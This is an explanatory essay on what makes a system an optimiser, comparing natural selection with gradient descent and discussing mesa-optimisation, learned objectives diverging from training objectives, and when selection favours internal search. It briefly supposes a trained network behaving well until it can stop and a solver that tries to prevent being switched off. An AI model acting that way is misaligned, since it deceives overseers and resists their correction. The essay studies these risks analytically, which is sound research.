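# How selection in evolution and machine learning produces optimisers, general intelligence and goal-directed behaviour

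## What is the difference between a system that has been optimised and one that optimises?

Natural selection and the training of neural networks both repeatedly keep or strengthen what scores well, until they produce something well fitted to a task, such as an eye or a program that recognises faces. Both of these are optimised systems, meaning that they owe their structure to an optimisation process. An optimised system need not optimise anything itself. An optimiser, in the narrow sense common in writing on AI safety, runs its own search, going through options and picking those that score well on an internal criterion. A chess program does this on every move, but a face recogniser does not.

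The difference matters because a system that runs its own search also has its own criterion, which may differ from the one the outer process used to select the system. Many cases are hard to classify, however. Dovetail, a research group working on the problem, writes in *Defining optimization* that there is no accepted formal definition and that people mostly feel they know optimisation when they see it.

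### Gradient descent and natural selection

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Numbers go in (the pixels of a photograph, say), the network combines them with its weights through many layers of simple arithmetic, and numbers come out, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. To train the network, engineers choose a loss function, which scores how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. With w for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, the rule is

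w ← w − η∇L(w)

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives the example of finding the square root of two by minimising (x² − 2)², which is zero at the answer. The first guess is x = 1, where the slope is 4x(x² − 2) = −4, so a step size of 0.001 moves the guess to 1.004. Repeating the calculation from each new guess gradually raises it to 1.41421. Training a network is the same procedure with millions or billions of weights in place of x.

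Reinforcement learning trains a program without a list of right answers. The program acts, its environment returns a number called the reward (such as points in a game), and training adjusts the weights so that behaviour that led to more reward becomes more likely.

Natural selection works without an engineer. Organisms vary, their offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others in a given environment, so the genes behind those variants become more common. Biologists measure this reproductive success as fitness. Inclusive fitness also counts the effect of an organism's behaviour on the reproduction of its relatives, who carry copies of many of the same genes.

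### Search against a stored criterion

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the most influential definition of an optimiser in this literature. Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar for elements that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Because both requirements concern the algorithm a system runs, good results alone do not make it an optimiser.

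The AI researcher Daniel Filan gives the example of a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably because a human designer searched through possible shapes for one that would. The designer was the optimiser, and the cap runs no algorithm.

The bottle cap is an easy case. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019), a reply to the paper, sets out a series of increasingly difficult ones. An ordinary thermostat stores a target temperature, which looks like a represented criterion, and it acts on the room through the heating. But it fails the test because it applies a fixed rule to the temperature it reads and never compares options. A plant achieves far more complicated results in far more complicated surroundings, with no target stored in any single identifiable place. Hubinger and colleagues treat plants as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected in advance.

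A guided missile comes closer to meeting the definition of an optimiser. It may use a simple world model, meaning information that lets it predict where its target will be, and it steers accordingly. Demski is not sure how real missiles work, but supposes that they use explicit formulae to steer. If so, the missile has a model and an objective but does not search, so it does not meet the definition. A chess program does, because it considers many moves, evaluates each and plays the best.

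Hubinger and colleagues also count humans as optimisers, because human brains run goal-directed search as well as heuristics. Humans fit the definition less closely than the chess program does. People plan, but the brain probably doesn't store anything like a single explicit objective function, and much of what people do in a day involves no weighing of options.

The paper also supplies most of the vocabulary. The base optimiser is the outer process that shapes a system, and the base objective is the criterion by which it selects, such as training loss, expected reward or reproductive fitness. A learned optimiser is a system produced by the base optimiser that is itself an optimiser. The paper introduced the word mesa-optimiser for such a system, with "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The word refers to the whole trained network, when the algorithm it implements is a search, and not to a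 small agent inside the network. The criterion that a learned optimiser uses in its own search is its learned objective, or mesa-objective.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes natural selection as a base optimiser, but natural selection would not strictly meet the paper's definition of an optimiser, because no part of nature stores a fitness function and consults it. The paper offers evolution as an evocative analogy and says the analogy probably won't hold up under close scrutiny.

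Programmers write the base objective but not the learned objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance in training. The two objectives can differ. Suppose an agent is trained to find its way through mazes to a door, with a reward of 1 for reaching the door and 0 otherwise. If every door in training is red and nothing else is, an agent that seeks red objects earns the same reward as one that seeks doors. In a maze with a blue door and red objects elsewhere, the two agents would take different routes.

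A system's behavioural objective is the one it appears to pursue, or more exactly the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring, from an agent's actions, a reward function that would explain them. The word "perfect" matters because many different reward functions will fit any finite record of behaviour. Everything has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap. The cap's might be "1 for doing what this bottle cap does, 0 for anything else", which is accurate but uninformative.

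According to the paper, looking inside a system helps predict its behaviour because its outputs no longer depend on the base objective once training stops. A learned optimiser computes them from its learned objective, so its behaviour in unfamiliar situations should follow that objective. This expectation is reasonable, but it can fail. A search runs inside a model of the world, as a commenter on *Selection vs Control* points out, and if the model is wrong, the search may not produce any particular outcome outside it.

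### Measuring results in bits

An older approach takes no interest in mechanism and measures how unlikely the result was. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a ranking of possible outcomes. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take the negative logarithm to base two:

optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least this good ÷ all outcomes)

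Finding the best of 1,024 options takes 10 bits of optimisation, because a random pick would succeed one time in 1,024, or 2¹⁰. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits because two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good. Each additional bit halves this fraction. If some outcomes are likelier than others, the fraction is replaced by the probability of doing at least as well by default.

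The formula doesn't reliably distinguish a system that optimises from one that has been optimised. Suppose an engineer tests 1,024 settings of a valve and fixes it at the best one. The valve then delivers a 10-bit result every day without searching for anything. The measure also leaves out the number of trials, as one of Yudkowsky's commenters complained, so an ingenious method and a brute-force one score the same if they reach the same result. Another commenter pointed out that a 10-bit outcome can be evidence against the presence of an optimiser, even though chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. This happens if every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits.

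Ranking outcomes also loses information about how much better one is than another. Coming second out of three is a greater achievement if second is almost as good as first than if it is barely better than last, but the ranking is the same in both cases. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring each outcome's utility relative to the worst one. This fails because adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can make the score arbitrarily low.

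Yudkowsky recognised that the formula would count too many things as optimisers. "It always lands heads" fully describes a coin that always lands heads, so there is no need to say that the coin wants heads. In his view, calling a system an optimiser is useful only when people can predict where it will end up better than they can predict the steps on the way, which rules out the bottle cap. He accepts that this makes the description's usefulness depend on the observer, since a powerful enough mind could predict a human being's steps mechanically and would not need to call the person an optimiser.

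Filan's second example is the liver. A person without a working liver earns no money, so a test based on how much worse things would go without a system would count the liver as an optimiser of its owner's bank balance. He later found that the same test can also miss real optimisers. His *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows a kind of thought experiment that philosophers use against the idea that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. In a case of this kind, a working optimiser has a backup that would produce the same result if the optimiser vanished. Removing the optimiser then makes no difference to the outcome, so the test doesn't count it as an optimiser even though it was optimising all along.

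### Selection and control

Demski objects that the 2019 definition covers only one of two quite different kinds of process, which he calls selection and control. A selection process can try any element of a space of options, gets feedback on each one it tries, and is judged only on its final output. Gradient descent on a network's weights is an example, and Demski counts natural selection as a powerful one, built from many rounds of filtering. A control process gets only one run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows a single path, each adjustment changes what it can do next, and nobody learns how the other paths would have gone. The optimisation power of a control process is therefore hard even to define, because the "space of possibilities" consists of things that never happened.

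Selection and control can nest inside each other. A chess program is a controller, because each move in a real game counts, but it chooses its moves by selecting among imagined ones. Evolution is a selection process that produces controllers. The 2019 definition excludes every controller that has no search inside it. Demski thinks this is a drawback, because systems seem to him to become agent-like somewhere on the ladder before the chess program. A trained network with no internal search might steer the world powerfully in a bad direction, but he adds that it would not do so through an explicitly reasoned plan to behave well until the moment came to stop. The two dangers call for different precautions.

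A definition that requires search also includes systems that nobody worries about, because a system can search internally without trying to influence the world at all. *Two senses of "optimizer"*, by a contributor to the 2019 paper, contrasts a program that solves linear programs (a kind of mathematical optimisation problem) with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from switching it off. The first may well be the better solver, but only the second tries to influence the state of the computer it runs on.

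Demski says he could not find a clean definition of the distinction between selection and control. Quality of feedback doesn't separate them, because a thermostat with perfect information is still a controller, and gradient descent is still selection even though in practice it works from noisy estimates. Whether a method is judged on its final result or as it goes along doesn't separate them either, because natural selection seems to be judged as it goes along. By the end he wonders whether selection and control are two kinds of object or two ways of analysing the same one.

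### Systems that return to a target

Flint applies the term "optimising system" to a whole physical system, machine and surroundings together, without asking which part does the optimising. A system qualifies if it tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations (the basin of attraction) to a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it along the way.

The square-root program fits the definition because, if its current guess is overwritten while it is running, the next steps bring the guess back. Flint overstates how far this goes, since he counts every number as a possible starting point. If the guess is overwritten with −1, it settles at −1.41421, where the function is also zero. If it is overwritten with 100, the first step overshoots to about −3,899 and the guesses then diverge. These exceptions don't undermine the definition, since every basin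 has an edge, as Flint himself insists.

A growing tree also fits the definition, because it grows back towards full size after losing a branch or even being felled at the base. Billiard balls do not fit, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap fails because its target and its basin are the same, with the water inside the bottle, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. Flint declines to say whether the liver is the part that optimises, and compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

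He adds some ways in which such systems differ. One is robustness, the number and size of the disturbances a system can absorb. Another is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that gets optimised. A robot moving a vase divides cleanly in this way, but a tree does not. The last is retargetability, whether a tiny change would make the system move towards a different target just as reliably. Altering a few memory cells does this for the robot, but no change that small will do it for a ball rolling into a valley.

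But this definition also counts the ball in the valley as an optimising system, which many readers will think is a mistake. Flint replies that optimisation comes in degrees, because a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over a barrier and gravity could not. Dovetail accepts this consequence in *Defining optimization*, which counts attractors as optimisers and treats agents as the more interesting subclass. Altair (2023) takes the same view in a *draft introduction to optimization* and wants to understand the weaker notion first.

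Thermodynamics raises two other difficulties. Any sealed system eventually runs down, so strictly none keeps its target forever, and the universe could also be called an optimiser of disorder. To answer the first, Flint would assume an outside source of power or judge a system only up to a stated time. To answer the second, he says the universe barely qualifies as an optimiser because disordered states make up nearly all of its basin. These replies seem adequate.

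The choice of target is a harder problem, because any system counts as having optimised if the end point of its path is called the target. Altair admits that his framework has this problem. Flint's requirement of a broad basin helps, since a fluke result will not recur after a disturbance, but someone still has to decide which configurations are possible and which belong together as a target. The clause that excludes the bottle cap would also exclude a very capable machine whose only aim is to keep a chess set exactly as it is, and which abandons that aim once anyone moves a piece, because its target is as large as its basin.

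Probably the most damaging objection comes from a critical review published with Flint's essay. The reviewer argues that Flint's definition is the attractor of dynamical systems theory under another name, and that it leaves out learning. Learning lets an agent steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without that requirement, the definition puts bacteria spreading through a population in the same class as a dangerous AI, although the two need entirely different remedies. Flint says that goal-directed agents are a narrower class than optimising systems, but he doesn't explain what distinguishes them.

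The table shows where the accounts disagree. It adds humans and a linear programming solver to Demski's cases. Neither Demski nor Flint discusses every row, and the remaining entries follow from their definitions.

| System | Searches against a stored criterion? | Selection or control? | Returns to a small target after a disturbance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | Neither | No |
| Thermostat | No | Control | Yes |
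| Plant | No | Control | Yes |
| Guided missile | No, if it steers by formula | Control | Yes, within its range |
| Chess program | Yes | Control, with selection inside | Yes, against opponents it can beat |
| Human | Yes, some of the time | Control, with selection inside | Yes |
| Solver of linear programs | Yes | Selection | Only if it works by repeated correction |

The choice of definition matters for the thermostat, the plant and the missile. A researcher who wants to know whether a network could form a plan that its designers never foresaw has reason to use the narrow definition, but one who wants to know whether the network will keep pushing towards some result would miss a great deal by using it.

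### Searching now or searching beforehand

Machine learning has its own way of dividing this territory, and it turns on when the work gets done. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay written at the AI company Conjecture, takes the terms from statistics. A direct optimiser meets a new situation x and works out an answer on the spot, by finding the action a that maximises some score:

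a* = argmaxₐ score(x, a)

The standard example of a system that optimises at the moment of use is a chess program that builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. An amortised optimiser did its optimising earlier. Training fitted a function f, with weights φ, to a large collection of situations and good answers, and in a new situation the system only evaluates f(x). The name comes from accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it over time. Training takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over every later use. The result is an amortised policy, a set of stored heuristics that the system applies without searching. Most neural networks work this way, and so, more crudely, does the welded valve.

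A direct optimiser improves with more computing time. It can, in principle, play superb chess from the rules alone, and it can find moves unlike any it has played before. An amortised player has to be trained on millions of games, and in unfamiliar positions it depends on how well its fitted function generalises. The essay concludes that amortised systems are likely to be much safer, because their behaviour should stay close to what they did in training. That tendency is plausible but not guaranteed, since a fitted function can generalise in ways its makers did not intend.

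Few capable systems are purely one or the other. AlphaGo, the Go program, searches through possible continuations, but it uses learned functions to suggest which moves to consider and to estimate how good the resulting positions are. People seem to be mixed as well. According to cognitive science research cited in the essay, they run on habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and plan when the task is new and they have the energy. According to the essay, even a language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering is doing a very basic kind of direct optimisation.

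On this view, a learned optimiser is a direct optimiser that arises inside an amortised one. Training selects only for a function that gives good answers, and for some problems the best available function may carry out a search.

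## How do natural selection and gradient descent each shape a system?

Natural selection changes which variants a population contains, whereas gradient descent changes the weights of a single model. But under some conditions their equations are almost identical.

### Price's definition of selection

The population geneticist George Price wanted a definition of selection that covered picking apples and trial-and-error learning as well as evolution. In *The Nature of Selection*, an essay published twenty years after his death, Price (1995) imagines flasks that hold solutions of different strengths. Someone pours a different amount from each flask into a separate beaker. If more comes from the stronger solutions, the average concentration is higher across the beakers than across the flasks.

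According to Price, selection occurs when the amount each thing passes on is non-randomly related to some property of that thing. Selection doesn't require anyone to have a preference, and random differences in the amounts passed on don't count. In evolution, the amount passed on is the number of offspring each parent has, and the offspring may differ from their parents.

Price also put this into an equation. Let z be a trait, such as beak length, and let w be relative fitness, meaning an organism's number of offspring divided by the population's average. Then the change in the average trait from one generation to the next is

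Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how much fitness and the trait vary together, and is the part of the change that selection causes. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring, and E averages this difference over all parents, weighted by their number of offspring. This term covers mutation and anything else that makes offspring differ from their parents.

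The Price equation holds for any change because it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average, as Frank (2025) acknowledges in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. Someone must supply the fitnesses before it can predict anything.

The replicator equation follows the shares of different types in a population. If type i has share pᵢ and average number of offspring Wᵢ, and W̄ is the average over the whole population, its share in the next generation is

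pᵢ′ = pᵢWᵢ ÷ W̄

Suppose three types of bird have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fitnesses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5. Average fitness is 0.5 + 0.33 + 0.30 = 1.13, so the new shares are about 0.44, 0.29 and 0.27. The second type's share falls because its fitness is below the average, even though its members leave more offspring than those of the most common type.

If the three types have beaks of 10, 12 and 14 millimetres, the average beak grows from 11.4 to about 11.65 millimetres, and Price's covariance term accounts for the whole increase. If every chick also grew a beak 0.1 millimetres shorter than its parent's, the last term would be −0.1 and the increase would fall to about 0.15 millimetres.

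### Lande's equation beside gradient descent

Many traits vary continuously and affect one another. For these, biologists use an equation that Russell Lande published in the 1970s. Here it is above the rule for gradient descent, with θ for the network's weights because w now stands for fitness:

Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄

Δθ = −η∇L(θ)

In Lande's equation, z̄ is a list of average trait values. The gradient ∇ln W̄ shows how the logarithm of mean fitness changes with a slight rise in each average. Selection moves the population up this slope and gradient descent moves the weights down the slope of the loss, but the difference in sign is only a convention.

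G takes the place of the step size η. Unlike η, which an engineer chooses, G depends on the population's own variation. It is a table of the genetic variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair. Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and only the first affects fitness, with a slope of 0.1. The first trait's average then rises by 0.1, and the second's rises by 0.05 even though it has no effect on fitness. If a trait has no genetic variation, selection cannot change its average.

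The gradient form of Lande's equation assumes that traits follow a bell curve. Without that assumption, the slope in the equation is the slope of the best straight-line fit of fitness to traits across the population. Frank shows that this slope becomes an ordinary gradient as the population narrows towards a single point. He also writes natural selection, gradient descent and many other algorithms as versions of one formula.

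Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that such a formula breaks algorithms into parts without establishing whether any of those algorithms could be a real evolutionary process. He proves that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a sample of the data at each step, faithfully simulates an evolving lineage if one adds random noise of exactly the right size. Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, does so only if one of its terms is changed.

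But Grimmer's proof assumes asexual reproduction, little variation within the lineage, and fitness that does not depend on what other organisms do. The two processes therefore agree exactly only in an idealised case.

### The replicator equation in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives each possible action a probability. A softmax policy stores a score θₐ for every action a and converts the scores into probabilities:

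π(a) = exp(θₐ) ÷ Σ_b exp(θ_b)

Policy gradient methods adjust the scores to raise the expected reward. One of them, the natural policy gradient, measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change and not by how much the scores do. Let q(a) be the reward to expect after taking action a. The method then amounts to adding ηq(a) to each score, which gives the formula in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025):

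π′(a) = π(a)exp(ηq(a)) ÷ Σ_b π(b)exp(ηq(b))

This is the replicator equation with actions in place of types and exp(ηq(a)) in place of fitness. If three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and factors of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, their probabilities change to 0.44, 0.29 and 0.27, as in the bird example. The "population" here is the set of actions available to one model.

The ordinary policy gradient is a distorted version of the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives this. Each action's score changes in proportion to π(a)(q(a) − q̄), where π(a) is the action's probability, q(a) is its expected reward and q̄ is the average reward. The extra factor π(a) makes a rare but successful action slow to spread. Two equally good actions keep the same ratio under the replicator equation, but under the ordinary gradient the more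 common one pulls further ahead. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) uses the correspondence to build a training rule for neural networks that omits the extra factor.

The match is exact only if every action in every situation has its own independent score. In a neural network, all the scores depend on shared weights, so making one action more likely also changes the scores of others. The program must also estimate q(a). *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) notes that the idealised form of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, follows the replicator equation only when these estimates are correct.

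### Where the two processes differ

A population can hold many solutions at once, but a model in training has one set of weights. Grimmer illustrates one consequence with a maze in which fitness is constant along the corridors and drops to zero at the walls. The gradient in a corridor is zero, so plain gradient descent would stay where it started. A population spreads along the corridors by mutation, loses the mutants that hit the walls, and eventually reaches the exit.

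Mutations are no more likely to occur because they would help. Any direction comes afterwards, from differences in how well the variants survive and reproduce. Gradient descent doesn't need to try variants, because an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the network and calculates the slope of the loss for every weight at once. It can do this only if the loss changes smoothly with the weights.

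The two processes also differ in how much information each step can add. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit he first derived in 1995. He measures information in a species' visible traits, so a population that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed gains one bit. He argues that if each pair of parents has N offspring, a species gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation over the long run. With four offspring per pair, the limit is one bit per generation across all traits combined.

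The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome has G positions, each good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. The fitter half of the offspring breed. With mutation alone, the population gains roughly one bit per generation. When parents mix their genes, it gains on the order of √G bits, because mixing keeps restoring a spread in fitness of about √G and each round of selection raises average fitness by a similar amount. For a genome of 100 million bits, that would be about 10,000 bits per generation.

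Worden calls MacKay's additive fitness absurd, since a protein does not work a little better with each correct letter in its gene. He also says fitness is at least multiplicative, because a chain of reactions fails if one step fails. That second objection is weak on its own, because MacKay's model uses only the ranking of offspring, and if no factor is zero, multiplying many equal advantages gives the same ranking as adding them. The objection about proteins is stronger, since the value of one letter depends on the others. But Worden concedes that his own derivation was not rigorous, and he and MacKay measure different kinds of information, so neither figure is a settled constant.

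No comparable figure exists for gradient descent. A gradient contains a number for every weight, but it cannot contain more information about the task than the examples used to compute it. When a language model learns to predict text, one step may use millions of words. The reward from a single pass-or-fail task provides at most one bit, so reinforcement learning can be nearly as short of information as evolution.

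Organisms also leave more or fewer offspring by chance, and the resulting random change in a population is called genetic drift. Darden and Cain (1989), in *Selection Type Theories*, follow the palaeontologists Elisabeth Vrba and Stephen Jay Gould in distinguishing selection from sorting, which is any difference in survival or reproduction, whatever the cause. Drift produces sorting without selection. According to *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post on natural selection and AI, selection can reliably act on a fitness difference s only if s times the effective population size is at least 1. With an effective population size of 10,000, the advantage must be at least 0.01 per cent. Stochastic gradient descent is also noisy, because it chooses training examples at random.

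Perhaps the largest difference is what each process adjusts. Gradient descent changes the same weights that compute the network's outputs. Natural selection changes genomes, which affect behaviour only through the growth of a body and, in animals that learn, through experience. The human genome could store about 700 megabytes. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) gives what it calls a naive estimate that at least 49 megabytes of this is information relevant to reproduction.

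A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to specify individually. Genes instead influence how nerve cells grow and link up, and how the links change with experience. The closest equivalent in machine learning would be a process that selected network designs and learning rules, then let each new network learn from scratch. If Worden is right that the brain's design gains less than one bit of information per generation, two million years of human evolution at 20 years a generation added less than about 12 kilobytes to that design.

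### Evolution strategies for language models

Researchers have recently trained copies of the same language model with both kinds of update. An evolution strategy makes a set of variants by adding random noise to all of a model's weights, scores each variant on a task, and moves the original towards the noise in the better ones. With N variants, εᵢ for the noise in variant i, and Zᵢ for its score after rescaling the scores to average zero, the update is

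θ ← θ + α(1/N)ΣZᵢεᵢ

The average of Zᵢεᵢ is the covariance between score and noise, so the update is Price's selection term multiplied by a step size α. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with unscaled scores, the average update is proportional to the gradient of a smoothed objective, which is the expected reward after random noise is added to the weights. Blind variation therefore estimates a gradient without backpropagation. The method still differs greatly from biological evolution, because it discards the variants after every step and keeps a single model.

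*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that random search can optimise billions of weights, which many researchers had assumed was impossible. It used only 30 variants per step. In the paper's test task, Countdown, a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Random search raised the accuracy of a model with 3 billion weights from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5 per cent. That run used GRPO, which samples several answers from one model and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely.

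*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared the methods on a newer model and found little of that advantage. After 100 steps, the evolution strategy scored 75.1 per cent on Countdown and GRPO scored 74.5 per cent. Across four tasks, neither method was far ahead.

The weights, however, had changed in very different ways. The evolution strategy moved them about 90 to 100 times as far from their starting values as GRPO did, in an almost perpendicular direction. Hoy and colleagues attribute this to drift. Most changes to the weights have no effect on the task, and in those directions the noise accumulates as a random walk whose expected squared length after T steps is

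α²Td ÷ N

where d is the number of weights. With their settings (α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights) the formula gives a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.3. Nearly all of the movement was therefore drift, and a tiny remainder did the learning.

Researchers disagree about whether such drift damages other abilities. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that a model trained this way steadily lost an earlier skill, and they blamed the size of the weight changes. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, training on the four tasks in turn with the evolution strategy lowered a general knowledge score from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 78.3. But scores on an instruction-following test rose with the evolution strategy and fell with GRPO. Ba and colleagues kept most other abilities intact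 with suitable settings, and suspect that earlier models had overfitted small training sets. Hoy and colleagues used only 200 examples per task, which fits that explanation.

Ba and colleagues also compared how varied the correct answers were. GRPO improved the model's single answers more than the evolution strategy did. But in 15 of 18 comparisons, models trained with GRPO on easy mathematics became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts. The evolution strategy raised the average on both measures. Two methods that select for reward can therefore produce models that differ in ways the reward didn't measure.

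### What selection leaves undecided

Selection responds only to a system's effects in the situations that actually arise. In evolution, Darden and Cain say, critical factors in the environment determine which differences between organisms matter. Selection cannot act on a difference that never affects survival or reproduction. Similarly, if two networks give the same outputs on every training example, a loss that scores only outputs will be the same for both, however differently they would behave elsewhere. For example, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red objects earn equal rewards as long as every door is red.

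A feature can still spread without having any effect of its own. Price's example is a prospector who picks out ore by the glint of gold. If the same rocks contain silver, he collects that too, without looking for it. Lande's covariances work in the same way, and a neutral feature can also spread by chance through drift.

Inductive bias is the tendency of a process to arrive at some solutions more often than others that do equally well. In training, it comes from the network's design, its starting weights and the update rule. For example, the two policy gradients treat ties differently. In evolution, it comes largely from which variants mutation tends to produce.

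Evidence suggests that both biases favour simplicity. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) examines how genetic sequences map to structures, using data on protein complexes and RNA, a model of gene regulation, and simulations of self-assembling tiles. In all of them, structures with short descriptions were exponentially more likely to arise. A symmetrical shape needs fewer separate instructions, so more genomes encode it. In simulations that rewarded shapes only for their size, symmetrical shapes still evolved far more often than their share of the possible shapes would predict.

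Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) report a similar bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They had small networks sort strings of seven binary digits into two classes. With random weights and no training, the networks produced simple rules, meaning those with compressible tables of answers, much more often than complex ones. The researchers accurately predicted which rules gradient descent would find by combining these frequencies with how well each rule fitted the training data. When they changed the spread of the starting weights to weaken the bias towards simplicity, the networks could still fit their training examples but did worse on new examples from simple rules.

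The close numerical match comes from a toy problem, so it doesn't establish how strong the bias is in a large language model. The simplest rule also isn't always the intended one, since "go to the red thing" is hardly more complicated than "go to the door". The bias towards simplicity may still help explain why training would produce a search procedure, which can be shorter than the list of responses it replaces. It may also influence which goals a trained system ends up with.

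## When does selection favour a system that searches or learns for itself?

Selection tends to favour a system that searches or learns for itself when situations vary widely but have enough in common for one procedure to handle them all. The alternative is a system with good responses stored in advance, as in an amortised policy.

### Tuning in advance or searching at run time

Hubinger and colleagues treat the choice as the division of a budget. Training supplies P bits of optimisation power, where each bit halves the range of policies still under consideration, and P is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The system will meet N different instances of its task, each of which needs a completely different policy. If training spends its bits on tuning the responses directly, it has to divide them among all N instances. It can also spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure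 that contributes x bits whenever it runs. The search works only on the instance that has actually come up, so x does not have to be divided by N. The total for each instance is

(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes this total largest. One more bit of search adds one bit to every instance and takes f′(x)/N bits of tuning away from each. It is therefore worth adding search until the next bit would cost N bits of training.

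Hubinger and colleagues don't specify f. Suppose the budget P is 10,000 and f(x) = x², so each extra bit of search uses more of the budget than the last. The best x is then N/2, provided the budget is large enough.

| Instances (N) | Best x | Bits per instance, tuning alone | Bits per instance, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

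With 10 instances, search improves the total by only 0.25 per cent. With 1,000 instances, the rule would set x at 500, but that much search would take 250,000 bits, and the budget limits x to 100. All of the training then goes into the search, and each instance gets ten times as much optimisation as tuning alone would give it.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the instances share nothing. Suppose instead that a tenth of the tuning helps in every instance and only the rest has to be divided among them. With 1,000 instances, tuning alone then gives each one 1,009 bits, about as many as it would give each of ten instances that shared nothing. The best x falls to about 5, and search again adds only about 0.25 per cent.

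The model also assumes that one search procedure works for every instance and takes the same amount of selection to produce however many instances there are. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same wherever it is applied. But a search needs a way to predict and score its options, and the rules of chess don't help with that in Go. If the instances had nothing in common, the system would have to discover the rules of each one. The model therefore fits best where situations share their rules but differ in the right response, as positions in a board game do. The best programs for Go, chess and shogi in 2019 searched through moves during play, although their programmers had written the search.

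Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague, because people can divide an environment into instances in several ways, and that available computing power limits x. They call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. It gives a reason to expect more run-time search in more varied environments, but it doesn't establish how varied an environment has to be for selection to favour search.

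### Other pressures for and against search

Search can also be an advantage when the task never varies, if training favours short programs. Directions through a maze get longer as the maze grows, but a general method for solving mazes stays short. A strong enough bias towards short programs might therefore produce a program that solves any maze, even after training on just one. Compression does not help when the data has no pattern, as with a classifier trained on random noise.

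Evolution favours short programs more directly than gradient descent does, because a genome is too small to list the brain's connections. Gradient descent has no such limit, so any pressure it applies towards short programs must come from its inductive bias or an explicit penalty.

Memory makes search easier, because a search takes many steps and must store intermediate results. A recurrent network, which passes information from each time step to the next, can calculate for longer than a network that must finish in one pass. Language models get a similar benefit when they write out their reasoning before answering.

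Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training a network to predict people could also favour search. People plan, so the network may need some machinery for planning to predict them, and it could then use that machinery to choose its own outputs. The same could happen when a network learns from text, since people wrote it. This is speculative, and a network might predict a chess player's moves quite well just by recognising familiar positions.

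Some tasks are too easy to need search. For example, a few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Search also takes time whenever the system runs, so a penalty on running time favours doing the work during training. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that developers spent far more computation on training most models than on running them, which favoured stored heuristics. This matters less for language models that reason at length before each answer. The paper also offers a conjecture, labelled speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem is ever a learned optimiser.

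Even a very useful search procedure may be hard to reach. Gradient descent and natural selection both work mostly by small improvements, so they need a path to the procedure along which performance rises at nearly every step. But part of a search procedure may be useless without the rest. For example, a network that generates plans but cannot distinguish good ones from bad gains nothing from them.

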